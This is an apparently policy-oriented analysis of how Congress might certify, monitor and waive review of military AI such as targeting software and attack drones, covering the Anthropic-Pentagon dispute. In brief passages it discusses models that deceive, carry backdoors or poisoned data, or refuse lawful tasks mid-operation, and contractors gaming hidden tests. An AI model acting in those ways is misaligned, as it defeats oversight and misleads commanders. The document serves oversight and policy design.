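Self-certification attracted support from both parties before military AI became a major issue in Congress. In November 2023, Republican John Thune introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* with seven other senators, including Roger Wicker, who now chairs the Armed Services Committee. Under the bill, companies would have certified that their "critical-impact" AI met standards set by the Commerce Department. The bill exempted systems meant solely for the Pentagon or intelligence agencies and expired when that Congress ended.

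MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, shows what can happen when companies assess their own compliance. In 2021 it reported a cybersecurity score of 104 to the Pentagon, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. The next year, a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. It corrected the score only in 2023, after the government subpoenaed it, and later paid $4.6 million to settle. The penalty may deter other contractors, but it came years after the Pentagon had relied on the false score.

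The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program largely because it could not trust the scores contractors gave themselves. Companies that handle only basic contract information still assess themselves. For more sensitive information, many must hire an accredited private assessor to check 110 security requirements every three years, and government assessors handle the highest level. The Pentagon had planned to begin the main phase of private assessments in November 2026. But it was reviewing the program in September 2026, according to Secureframe (2026), which sells compliance software, so a drafter would need to check which requirements are in force.

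An assessor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues tested a remedy on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Congress could easily write the same rules into an AI law, though judging targeting software is much more complex than measuring smokestack emissions.

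Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act would extend the CMMC approach to AI. It directs the Pentagon to write a security framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must then build the framework into its acquisition rules and CMMC. The framework must address insider threats, poisoned training data and tampering by adversaries, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of these protections against slower AI development. Its progress report to the defense committees was due by June 16, 2026.

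Section 1513 covers security but not whether a system works. A company could fully protect System B, the targeting software, from theft and still sell a product that mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. A certifier could save some work by accepting a section 1513 assessment as proof that nobody had tampered with the model, but would still have to test the system's performance.

ARI wants companies to demonstrate privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before they win a contract, and to record the results on its proposed model card. Commercial developers publish such cards voluntarily, but defense contractors would have to deliver them and list the uses for which a system is unsuitable. Requiring this before the award gives the Pentagon bargaining power, since a company that wants a contract is more likely to hand over embarrassing results than one that already has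 the money. But the company would still select the evidence that buyers judge.

Government testing of military AI has some precedent. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the Pentagon approves Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before operational use. They give it tasks that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. This account relies on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. It shows that testers can evaluate a company's model without the company in charge. It does not show that they had the training data or the company's own logs, or that they tested the model inside a targeting system.

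### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some people hoped that AI companies' terms of use would restrain the military while Congress debated, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that hope. The Pentagon had been using Claude since 2024 under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

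Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the military, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

The Pentagon argued that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons without human involvement. The department's concern was who would decide. Emil Michael, the research under secretary, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told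 him the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception. A commander could hardly rely on a tool under those conditions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, citing the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

The distrust deepened further over the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic asked how the military had used Claude in the operation. Pentagon officials worried that the company might try to limit such uses. In court, Michael cited an Anthropic executive's question about an unnamed operation, but no one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

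On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about the results:

- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban, though she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.
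- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, 2–1. The majority called it "deeply sobering" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

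Whoever wins, the dispute suggests that contract terms are a poor substitute for public rules. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits, so the limits worked only as long as the Pentagon chose to honor them. They also applied to only one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

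The public cannot easily read such terms either. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that many were heavily redacted. The Pentagon also has a point about legitimacy, because even people who like Anthropic's limits might not want another company's executives to decide what the armed forces may do.

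A certifier could settle the factual part of the dispute. Testers can check Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and a public finding would apply to every company's models. They can also check whether a model might refuse a lawful task during an operation, as the Pentagon fears. Congress would still have to decide whether the military should use such weapons at all.

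But the case could make a certifier's work harder. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company that fears exclusion may also hesitate to admit that its model performs badly at something the Pentagon wants. A certification law should bar the Pentagon from penalizing a company for giving the certifier unfavorable evidence, while still allowing it to buy a better product from another company.

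### Reporting thefts and strange behavior

Gillibrand's bill would require developers of the most advanced AI models to report problems after the sale. According to the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026) from her office, they would have 72 hours to report security breaches and seven days to report worrying behavior. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. The breaches include theft of model weights and poisoning of training data. Reportable behavior includes deception and an unexpected ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

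The seven-day clock is weak because it starts only when the company discovers that the issue "is material", as Senator Gillibrand's office put it in a press release. Boeing learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors did not work on most MAX jets. It decided that the fault did not affect safety, and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. System B's maker might likewise notice that the software is ranking ambulances as troop carriers and take 30 days to decide that this is material. If the company and the Pentagon then each used their full seven days, Congress would hear about it on day 44, after System B had produced 44,000 nominations at 1,000 a day.

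Starting the clock when an employee first records the problem would avoid this. It would produce more false alarms, so the first report could be a few lines long, with an analysis to follow. The company should also send that first report directly to the certifier, who may need to suspend the certificate.

The duty would miss many failures even with these changes. The maker of System A's small image-recognition model is probably not a "frontier" developer. And if a supplier cannot see how the military uses its model, as was true of Anthropic, the military alone will notice most errors. The Pentagon should have the same duty to report them to the certifier.

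### Specimen access terms for System B

If a defense contractor builds System B on another company's general-purpose model, a statute could require terms like these in both companies' contracts. The time limits and percentages are illustrative.

1. The contractor shall place the exact version it proposes to field, including the weights, on a secure government network. The certifier may run and examine it there without either company present.
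2. The contractor shall provide all the data it used to adapt the model to targeting. The developer of the underlying model shall describe its training data and run searches of them at the certifier's request.
3. Within ten days of a request, both companies shall deliver complete logs of every test relevant to targeting, including failed and abandoned runs.
4. The certifier may interview any engineer who worked on the system without managers present. Neither company may punish an engineer for answering.
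5. Neither company may see the certifier's final test material in advance or train a model on it.
6. Both companies shall report theft, tampering or unexpected behavior to the certifier within 72 hours of first recording it.
7. The certifier may use company material only to certify the system and to monitor it afterward. Its staff may not work on a competing product for two years after they last had access.
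8. If either company withholds material, the certifier shall not issue a certificate, and the Pentagon shall hold back 10% of that company's payments until it complies.

The third term matters because selective reporting can hide failures. A system that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing a series of 299 trials without a failure. But if a company ran ten such series and submitted only the best one, it would have about a 40% chance of showing a clean record. The certifier can discount that record only if it knows about the other nine series.

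Access to the software also makes fraud easier to catch, because testers can replay old inputs with little effort. Suppose a contractor submits 1,000 test records, 20 of them invented, and a rerun always exposes an invented result. A certifier that reruns 100 records chosen at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one invented record. With only five invented records, the chance falls to about 41%, so the certifier should rerun more of the tests that matter most.

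AI companies would probably object most to the first term, since the weights may be their most valuable property and each additional copy could be stolen. A developer with plenty of commercial customers could decline to sell to the Pentagon. The seventh term would help a little. A weaker alternative would let the developer keep the weights encrypted in an approved data center while the certifier ran unlimited tests there. The certifier could then see how System B performs on test cases of its own, but it would have a harder time finding a hidden backdoor because it could not examine the model's internal workings. The certificate should state that this examination was not done, and the certifier could require a separate program, which it can inspect, to block nominations of protected sites.

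## Keeping certification valid when software changes

A certificate covers the version of a system that the certifier tested, but contractors keep changing the software after delivery, as the military wants them to, because enemies change their tactics. Suppose System A, the attack drone, receives an update every month, and the certifier requires 2,995 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. If every update made the old evidence worthless, testers would need 35,940 trials a year, or about 98 a day. At the invented price of $50,000 per drone, flying them all live would cost about $1.8 billion a year. Even the looser 1% standard, with 299 trials per update, would require 3,588 trials a year.

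Leaving software updates unreviewed would also be dangerous. If each monthly update had a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 22% after a year and 52% after three.

Testers can avoid much of this work by comparing the new version with the old one. Suppose they run 100,000 recorded scenes through both versions of System A's recognition software, which must decide in each scene whether to attack, and the versions disagree on 600. Since there are only two choices, exactly one version is right in each of those 600 scenes, and experts need to examine only those. If the new version is right in 350 and wrong in 250, its overall error rate has fallen by 0.1 percentage points. But if 180 of the 250 new mistakes involve tractors, the certifier has found a problem that the overall error rate would not have revealed.

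A recording cannot show what happens when the drone turns for a second look, so some live flights are still needed. Testers could fly 59 trials after each update, enough to rule out a 5% failure rate if none fails, and repeat the full 2,995 once a year. That comes to 3,703 flights a year, about a tenth of the original number. But between the yearly tests, confidence in the 0.1% figure would depend on using the replayed scenes to find faults that cause failures less than 5% of the time.

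### Three years, or until something significant changes

The U.S. Senate bill from Coons and Reed relies mainly on a fixed schedule. Each verification is valid for three years, after which the system goes through review again "as if it had not been deployed". A "substantially similar variant" of a verified system also counts as verified, but the bill does not define that phrase or say who decides whether a variant qualifies. With monthly updates, 36 versions of System A could reach troops between reviews.

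The variant clause might allow a chain in which each version resembles the one before it but the last hardly resembles the first. A strict reading would prevent this, because the clause covers variants of systems verified through an actual review, so each new version would have to resemble a reviewed version. A drafter should state that explicitly. The renewal clause also needs repair. It sends an expired system for review under "such paragraph", which literally refers to the paragraph on the three-year period, and that paragraph contains no review procedure. The clause also doesn't specify whether units must stop using the system while they wait.

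*S. 4682* (Kelly, 2026) ties retesting to events instead. The operational test director's certificate must rest on tests that include "retesting following any significant software update or change in operational environment". The bill sets no expiry date and does not specify who decides what is significant. The military needs the certificate to field a weapon, but nothing in the bill cancels it if the military later installs an update and skips the retest.

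| Change | Coons-Reed | Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| System A's vision model, retrained to recognize a new tank | Still verified if "substantially similar"; the test director may order tests | Retest if the update is "significant" |
| System A, moved from a desert to a snowy forest | Still verified; monitoring should detect the change | Retest |
| System B's language model, replaced with another company's | Perhaps still verified, if the bill covers System B at all | No certificate needed before or after |

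Retraining a drone's vision model may change millions of the model's weights without changing a line of the drone's ordinary code. A program office could call that a small update because the drone has the same camera, warhead and controls. Counting changed lines of code or comparing features would therefore be a poor way to judge whether an update is significant. It would be better to measure how many scenes, and what kinds, lead the old and new models to give different outputs.

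Kelly's rule works much better when the drone moves to a new theater, where its software is the same but the test evidence no longer applies. Maven's recognition software had this problem in Ukraine. Coons and Reed would require monitoring to detect such changes, but the drone would remain verified whatever the monitoring found. Kelly's wording could cover too many changes, since rain also changes the operational environment. A certificate limited to the conditions tested would make clear which changes need a new finding.

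The language model in System B, the targeting software, could realistically be replaced, since the Pentagon plans to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work. The officers might see the same screens while a different model ranked the targets. Even a more accurate model could make new mistakes that officers had not learned to catch. A supplier might also update a hosted model without changing its name, and a headquarters could alter the model's behavior by editing its standing instructions. The certificate should therefore identify the exact model, instructions and settings, and the contract should forbid replacing the model without notice.

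An expiry date is useful even when the software has not changed. Performance declines as enemies learn how a system behaves and as the places and objects it encounters gradually stop resembling its training data. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing fielded models for this decline, called model drift, but notes that experts have not agreed on how often. Three years is therefore a guess, and Congress could make it a maximum and let the certifier set shorter periods for systems that change quickly.

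### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical software. Under its ordinary rules, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that "could significantly affect" a device's safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer judges first whether a change is significant. In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes when the manufacturer first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

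The FDA finalized its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It calls for three documents:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the scores an update must reach and the way it reaches users.
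3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both one by one and in combination.

A manufacturer cannot release an update under the plan if the update fails the tests. Changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so a program cleared to find lung nodules cannot become one that diagnoses strokes. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

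An early example was Caption Guidance, software that coaches a nurse or doctor through taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 and highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change plan in its 2021 action plan for medical AI. This shows that a regulator can approve changes to a trained model in advance. It is weaker evidence that devices stay safe after such changes, because the FDA's public summaries usually describe change plans briefly and seldom report how later updates performed.

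A plan for Systems A and B might divide changes like this:

| Change | Covered by the plan? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| More training images of vehicles System A may already attack | Yes | Replayed scenes and 59 live flights |
| A security fix that leaves the recognition model alone | Yes | Proof that the model file is identical, plus tests of the repaired part |
| A new type of target | No | Full tests on that target and on civilian objects that resemble it |
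| A new theater or season | No | Full tests in those conditions |
| A different language model in System B | No | Full tests with the officers who will use it |

The plan does not cover the language model because a manufacturer cannot predict how a model that does not exist yet will behave. Retraining on more pictures of the same tanks is a narrow enough change that the manufacturer can predict and check its effects.

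The FDA lets the manufacturer run the tests and judge whether an update passed. For weapons, the certifier should keep the test scenes secret and run them on its own network. If automated, this could take only hours. The contractor would still learn a little from every pass or fail, and after enough attempts could tune the software to the hidden scenes, so the certifier should regularly replace some of them.

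Each version should also be compared with the one that passed the last full test. If a rule allowed each update to raise the failure rate by up to 0.1 percentage points over the previous version, twelve updates could raise it from 1% to 2.2%.

Medicine is a less useful guide to dealing with enemies, because tumors do not adapt to a hospital's software. An army might repaint its trucks within days of learning what fools System A. A military plan should therefore let the contractor respond quickly to known kinds of deception, as long as the response only makes the drone hold fire more often. A change that makes the drone attack more objects should wait for the full tests.

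### What to record after fielding

Kelly's bill would require systems to keep records of target selection, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for someone to review an attack afterward, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Just Security found that the 2026 bills give little guidance about which records an investigator would need.

For System B, a useful record would include:

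- the version of the model and its instructions;
- the images and reports behind each nomination;
- the target's rank and the software's stated confidence;
- how long the officer looked at it, and what the officer decided;
- what the military later learned about the target.

System A is harder to monitor because the drone destroys itself when it attacks. It can transmit its last images and its reason for attacking while the radio link works. After the link fails, the record may be lost with the drone, so unsupervised attacks would also be the hardest to investigate. A certifier could require a second drone or a relay to collect the data, or else limit unsupervised attacks to areas that another sensor can watch.

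Monitoring also takes time to reveal a problem. Suppose the share of wrong nominations from System B rises from 2% to 4%. Auditors who accept a 5% risk of a false alarm need to check about 390 nominations to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 50 a day, that takes eight days. If System B produces 1,000 nominations a day, it will make about 160 extra wrong nominations in that time. Checking 200 a day would cut the delay to two days, but auditors need independent evidence about each target, which may be scarce in enemy territory.

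The certifier should receive these records directly, because a program office has reasons to explain a problem away before passing it on. The contractor needs enough of the records to fix the problem. Coons and Reed would instead leave the monitoring to the part of the Pentagon that owns the system, in coordination with the research under secretary and the test director.

### When to suspend a certificate

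Neither Kelly nor Coons and Reed provide for suspending a certificate early. Coons and Reed would require a way for people to switch off a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways, but would not require anyone to use it. A program office could argue against suspension by citing their instruction to treat a verification as valid for three years.

Some triggers can be automatic because they involve no judgment. The certificate should stop applying to any copy running neither the certified version nor an update the plan allows. It should also stop applying if the records stop arriving without explanation, or if a contractor reports that someone has tampered with the model.

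Mistakes in combat need a more careful rule. If System A has an error rate of exactly 1%, the most its standard allows, 1,000 attacks will include about ten errors, so suspending it after any error would ground a drone that meets its standard. Sixteen or more errors would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, so 16 is a reasonable alarm threshold. The certifier should also be able to act at once on a cluster of errors, such as three attacks on school buses in one morning, even if the total is below 16.

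The statute should let the certifier suspend a single version, mode or place of use without removing the whole system from service. For example, the certifier could suspend the latest update and return units to the previous version, or suspend attacks made without a radio link and leave the supervised mode available. Returning to the previous version may reopen a security hole that the update closed. The statute should also require a decision within a few days on whether to restore the certificate, so that a precautionary suspension does not become a lasting ban because nobody reviewed it.

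### Three proposals for collecting incidents

Logs record what the machine did but omit problems that crews notice, such as a confusing screen or a warning that everyone has learned to ignore. Kelly's bill and the two chambers' defense bills would each create a central place to collect reports of such incidents. The compromise text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on December 8 may contain a version of either chamber's provision, or neither.

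| Proposal | What it would collect | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Failures, unintended behavior, near misses and wrongly selected targets, even if nobody attacked them | Classified briefing to the defense committees at least twice a year |
| Senate section 1647 | Failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Part of the same section as the review of weapons and targeting AI |
| House section 1502 | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Protection for people who disclose problems |

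The Senate committee calls its version a "centralized incident reporting repository" in a summary quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The House program, which Representative Sara Jacobs of California championed, also covers vulnerabilities, so a tester who found a pattern that fools System A could report it before any enemy used it. MeriTalk describes a program that would run from development and testing through operation. But *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley about an early draft, found many details vague.

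Kelly's list is the most specific. His bill would also let operators report worries about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". The requirement to report wrongly selected targets probably covers bad nominations from System B. At 2% of 1,000 nominations a day, that would mean 20 reports a day, or about 7,300 a year. Officers would not write that many by hand during a campaign. The software should file routine reports automatically when an officer rejects a target, so that people write reports only about what surprised them.

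The bill gives the test director, who would issue the certificates, no right to see the repository. The Secretary would run it and decide which findings to share within the department. Drafters should add the test director to the list of people with access and correct the bill's statement of purpose, which refers to "artificial incident capabilities".

### How aviation collects near misses

Kelly would have the Secretary model the repository on aviation safety reporting but does not name a system. The best-known American system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own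 pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning on to TWA's.

The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove names before sharing what they learn. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

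The military could have a neutral office collect reports from crews, remove their names and send the reports to the certifier. Crews may fear reporting directly to a certifier that can take away a drone they depend on. Machine logs would still go to the certifier in full.

Voluntary reports cannot show how often something goes wrong, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. They also do no good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 times since October 2021 that an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other near the airport, including 85 in which they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route. Kelly's bill would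 require the Pentagon to analyze incidents and share the lessons, but would not require anyone to fix a problem. Requiring a written response to the certifier about each serious trend, within perhaps 30 days, would make inaction easier to see.

### Civilian deaths without a malfunction

Just Security's main criticism is that the monitoring proposals focus on technical failures and that few specifically require reports of civilian harm or overreliance on the software. Kelly's list of reportable events doesn't mention civilian harm, although the Secretary could add it. His bill would separately establish an office to reduce and respond to civilian harm, but it doesn't connect that office to the incident repository.

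Suppose System B correctly identifies a rocket launcher, the officer approves the attack, and the explosion kills a family sheltering next door. Nobody would have to file a report, because the software worked and the target matched both the commander's intent and the rules of engagement. If System B regularly ranked launchers near homes above equally useful targets in open fields, that pattern might never show up in the repository.

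The military also misses many deaths when it relies on its own observations. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. In the areas they studied in detail, about one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Those areas may not represent the whole campaign, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

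Congress could require a report whenever a covered system selected, nominated or ranked the target of an attack and there is credible information that the attack killed or injured civilians, whether or not the system malfunctioned. The information could come from aid groups, journalists and survivors as well as the military. Each report should record the software version and its role in the attack, so that the certifier could compare versions and compare attacks planned with and without AI. Such a comparison might also show that the software reduces civilian deaths. Commanders may worry that a report will be read as an admission of guilt. The Air Force handles this problem after crashes by separating the safety investigation, which protects witnesses' statements, from the legal one. The same separation would let the certifier learn what happened without shielding anyone who broke the law.

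## Waivers, exemptions and the cost of delay

Certification takes time, and soldiers can die while they wait for a weapon. Critics argue that a country that reviews its weapons carefully will fall behind rivals that don't. A waiver can let troops use an urgently needed system before it is certified, but a loosely written waiver would let the Pentagon avoid certification altogether.

### The case for speed

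Both Congress and the Pentagon have complained about slow fielding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" among the weaknesses that operations in 2026 exposed. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten the approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Senator Slotkin also wants the Pentagon to field AI "at speed and at scale", according to *AI Guardrails Act*, her office's summary of her bill.

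Delays matter more for drones than for most weapons because enemies adapt to drones quickly. In Ukraine, both armies have changed their drones' radio frequencies and software within weeks of meeting new jamming. If an enemy needed six months to learn how to defeat System A, the attack drone, a three-month review would use up half of the drone's useful life.

Troops can die when equipment arrives late. In February 2005, Marine officers in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) because roadside bombs were killing troops in Humvees. Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not make the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority until May 2007. The Pentagon's inspector general later faulted Marine Corps officials for failing to act on the request. Safety tests did not cause the delay. Once Gates intervened, the Pentagon ordered thousands of vehicles before testing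 had finished. The number of lives lost to the delay is disputed. Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012) that moderately armored vehicles had saved many lives but that replacing them with MRAPs brought little further benefit.

In another case from the same war, Marines asked in 2005 for lasers that dazzle drivers, so that they could warn cars approaching a checkpoint without shooting at them. They did not receive the lasers until early 2007, partly because the model they wanted had not cleared a safety review. In the meantime, troops at checkpoints had fewer ways to stop a car without firing on it.

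A review is worth the wait if it would be expected to save more lives than are lost during the delay. Suppose System A would save two soldiers' lives a month and certification takes three months, so the delay leads to six deaths. Suppose also that a hidden fault, if there is one, would kill 30 people before anyone stopped using the drone. The review is then worth the wait only if it has more than a 20% chance (6 divided by 30) of finding and fixing such a fault. But if the contractor needs two of those three months to build the drones anyway, the review adds only one month of delay and two deaths, and the break-even chance falls to about 7%.

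The harm from a review therefore depends on the delay it adds, which may be much shorter than the review itself. The harm is also smaller when troops already have a usable system. If a supplier offers a better language model for System B, the targeting software, staff can keep using the old certified version during the review, so they go without only the improvement.

### How often reviews cause the delay

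No public figures show how long the senior review under Directive 3000.09 takes or whether it has ever delayed a weapon. No one has published comparable data on tests of military AI either.

The best evidence on delay comes from large conventional programs. In 2015, GAO examined 454 programs that the operational test director had overseen in the previous five fiscal years. Acquisition officials identified significant disputes with the director over testing in only 42 of them, and GAO found limited effects on cost and schedule. In 2011, the director's office reviewed 67 delayed programs. Faults revealed by testing contributed to the delay in about five-sixths of them, while trouble running the tests contributed in about one-eighth. The office had an interest in that result, but GAO, which did not, reached a similar conclusion.

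Other problems also slow urgent requests. In a 2010 review of the Pentagon's process for urgent needs, GAO blamed delays on poor training in how to use the process, uncertain funding and a preference for immature technology.

These findings are less reassuring for drones than for ships or fighter aircraft. A 90-day review adds about 5% to a five-year program but 50% to a six-month one. At 30 flights a day, testers could complete the 299 trials for one condition in ten days, or all 1,495 trials for five conditions in about 50 days, but waiting for a free test range could easily take longer. More ranges would reduce that wait without weakening any standard. The negotiated defense authorization bill of December 8 contains sections on regional test hubs and on test corridors for small drones, according to the U.S. House of Representatives text.

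Rushing can also cause delays. If testers find a serious fault after the Army has received 5,000 drones, the Army may have to withdraw them all and wait for a repair. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that loosening test requirements would also make it harder for the Pentagon to check whether contractors' promises are technically feasible. Gallego also warned in his June letter to Hegseth that compressed testing could put troops at risk.

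### The Barrier Removal Board

The Pentagon had already created a general way to waive its own rules. Hegseth set up a Barrier Removal Board in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the strategy's possible "blockers" include test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. Hegseth described what appears to be the same body as a "SWAT team" inside the research under secretary's office, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If the team cannot remove an obstacle, it can take the matter to the deputy secretary.

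Basumallik and colleagues quote the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is much harder to defend for System A than for software that drafts memos, where it may be true. The strategy's general statement does not distinguish between them.

The board can waive only nonstatutory requirements, so it could not waive a certificate that Congress required by law. But it might be able to waive standards set under that law. For example, if the law required a certifier inside the Pentagon to choose a maximum failure rate, that rate would be a Pentagon standard, and the board could claim the power to waive it. The certification law should therefore state that no official may waive a standard issued under it except through its own waiver clause.

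The existing duty to notify Congress may also not cover the board's decisions. Section 1061 of the 2026 defense authorization act applies to "any waiver under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", or a successor directive, as quoted in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. If the board used the January strategy to waive a testing rule in another Pentagon document, the department could argue that it did not have to notify Congress. Requiring notice of every waiver for a covered system, whatever its legal basis, would remove that argument.

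The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The certifying board described earlier would have 90 days for each review. Both time limits could be met if suppliers gave the board early access to new models, but the contracts would have to require it. Otherwise officials would have a reason to seek a waiver for System B every time a supplier released a model.

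### What each waiver allows

The 2026 bills and the directive would waive quite different things.

| What officials may skip | Who decides | On what ground | For how long | When Congress hears | May the official delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: the senior review | Deputy Secretary | "Urgent military need" | No limit | Within 30 days afterward | The directive names only the deputy secretary |
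| Slotkin: the rule on human judgment and supervision | Secretary | Extraordinary circumstances, and errors no more likely than those of trained operators | One year, with unlimited renewals | Within 5 days afterward | No |
| Coons-Reed: the updated legal review | Research under secretary | "Real-world conflict" or "compelling national interest" | Unclear | No separate notice | The bill doesn't forbid it |
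| Gillibrand: advance notice to Congress | Secretary | Extraordinary circumstances | Delays notice only | Within 48 hours after first use | The bill doesn't forbid it |
| January strategy: nonstatutory requirements | Barrier Removal Board | The requirement slows AI down | No stated limit | No stated duty | Not applicable |

Federal law generally lets the Secretary delegate powers to subordinates "unless specifically prohibited by law". Slotkin's words "without delegation" prohibit this for waivers, so the Secretary must sign each one personally, which makes it harder to treat them as routine paperwork.

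Slotkin's clause is the strictest of the group, but it is weak on renewals. The Secretary must send Congress a written certification to renew a waiver. A longer package, which includes test results, is due after the Secretary issues a waiver for development or fielding, or after a major modification, but the U.S. Senate text does not list renewals separately. A Secretary could argue that a renewal needs only the certification, so Congress might never see results from the drone's first year of use. Adding "or renewal" to the list would prevent this.

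The Coons-Reed clause is the hardest to interpret. It lets the under secretary "temporarily waive" the updated legal review "for longer than one year" if the military is deploying the system in a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The sponsors may have left out a word and meant "for *no* longer than one year". Read literally, the Senate text permits only waivers longer than a year and sets no upper limit. It could also mean that shorter waivers need no special justification, but nothing else in the bill grants the power to issue them. Congress should clarify which meaning it intends.

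It is also strange that Coons and Reed offer an emergency waiver for this legal review but no comparable one for the under secretary's verification, which is likely to take longer. Lawyers can review a small drone without waiting for a test range, so skipping their work probably saves little time. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 did the opposite, allowing waivers of its review requirements "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". A waiver would leave the preliminary legal review in place, but that review happens before prototyping, when lawyers may not know how the finished weapon will behave or where commanders will use it.

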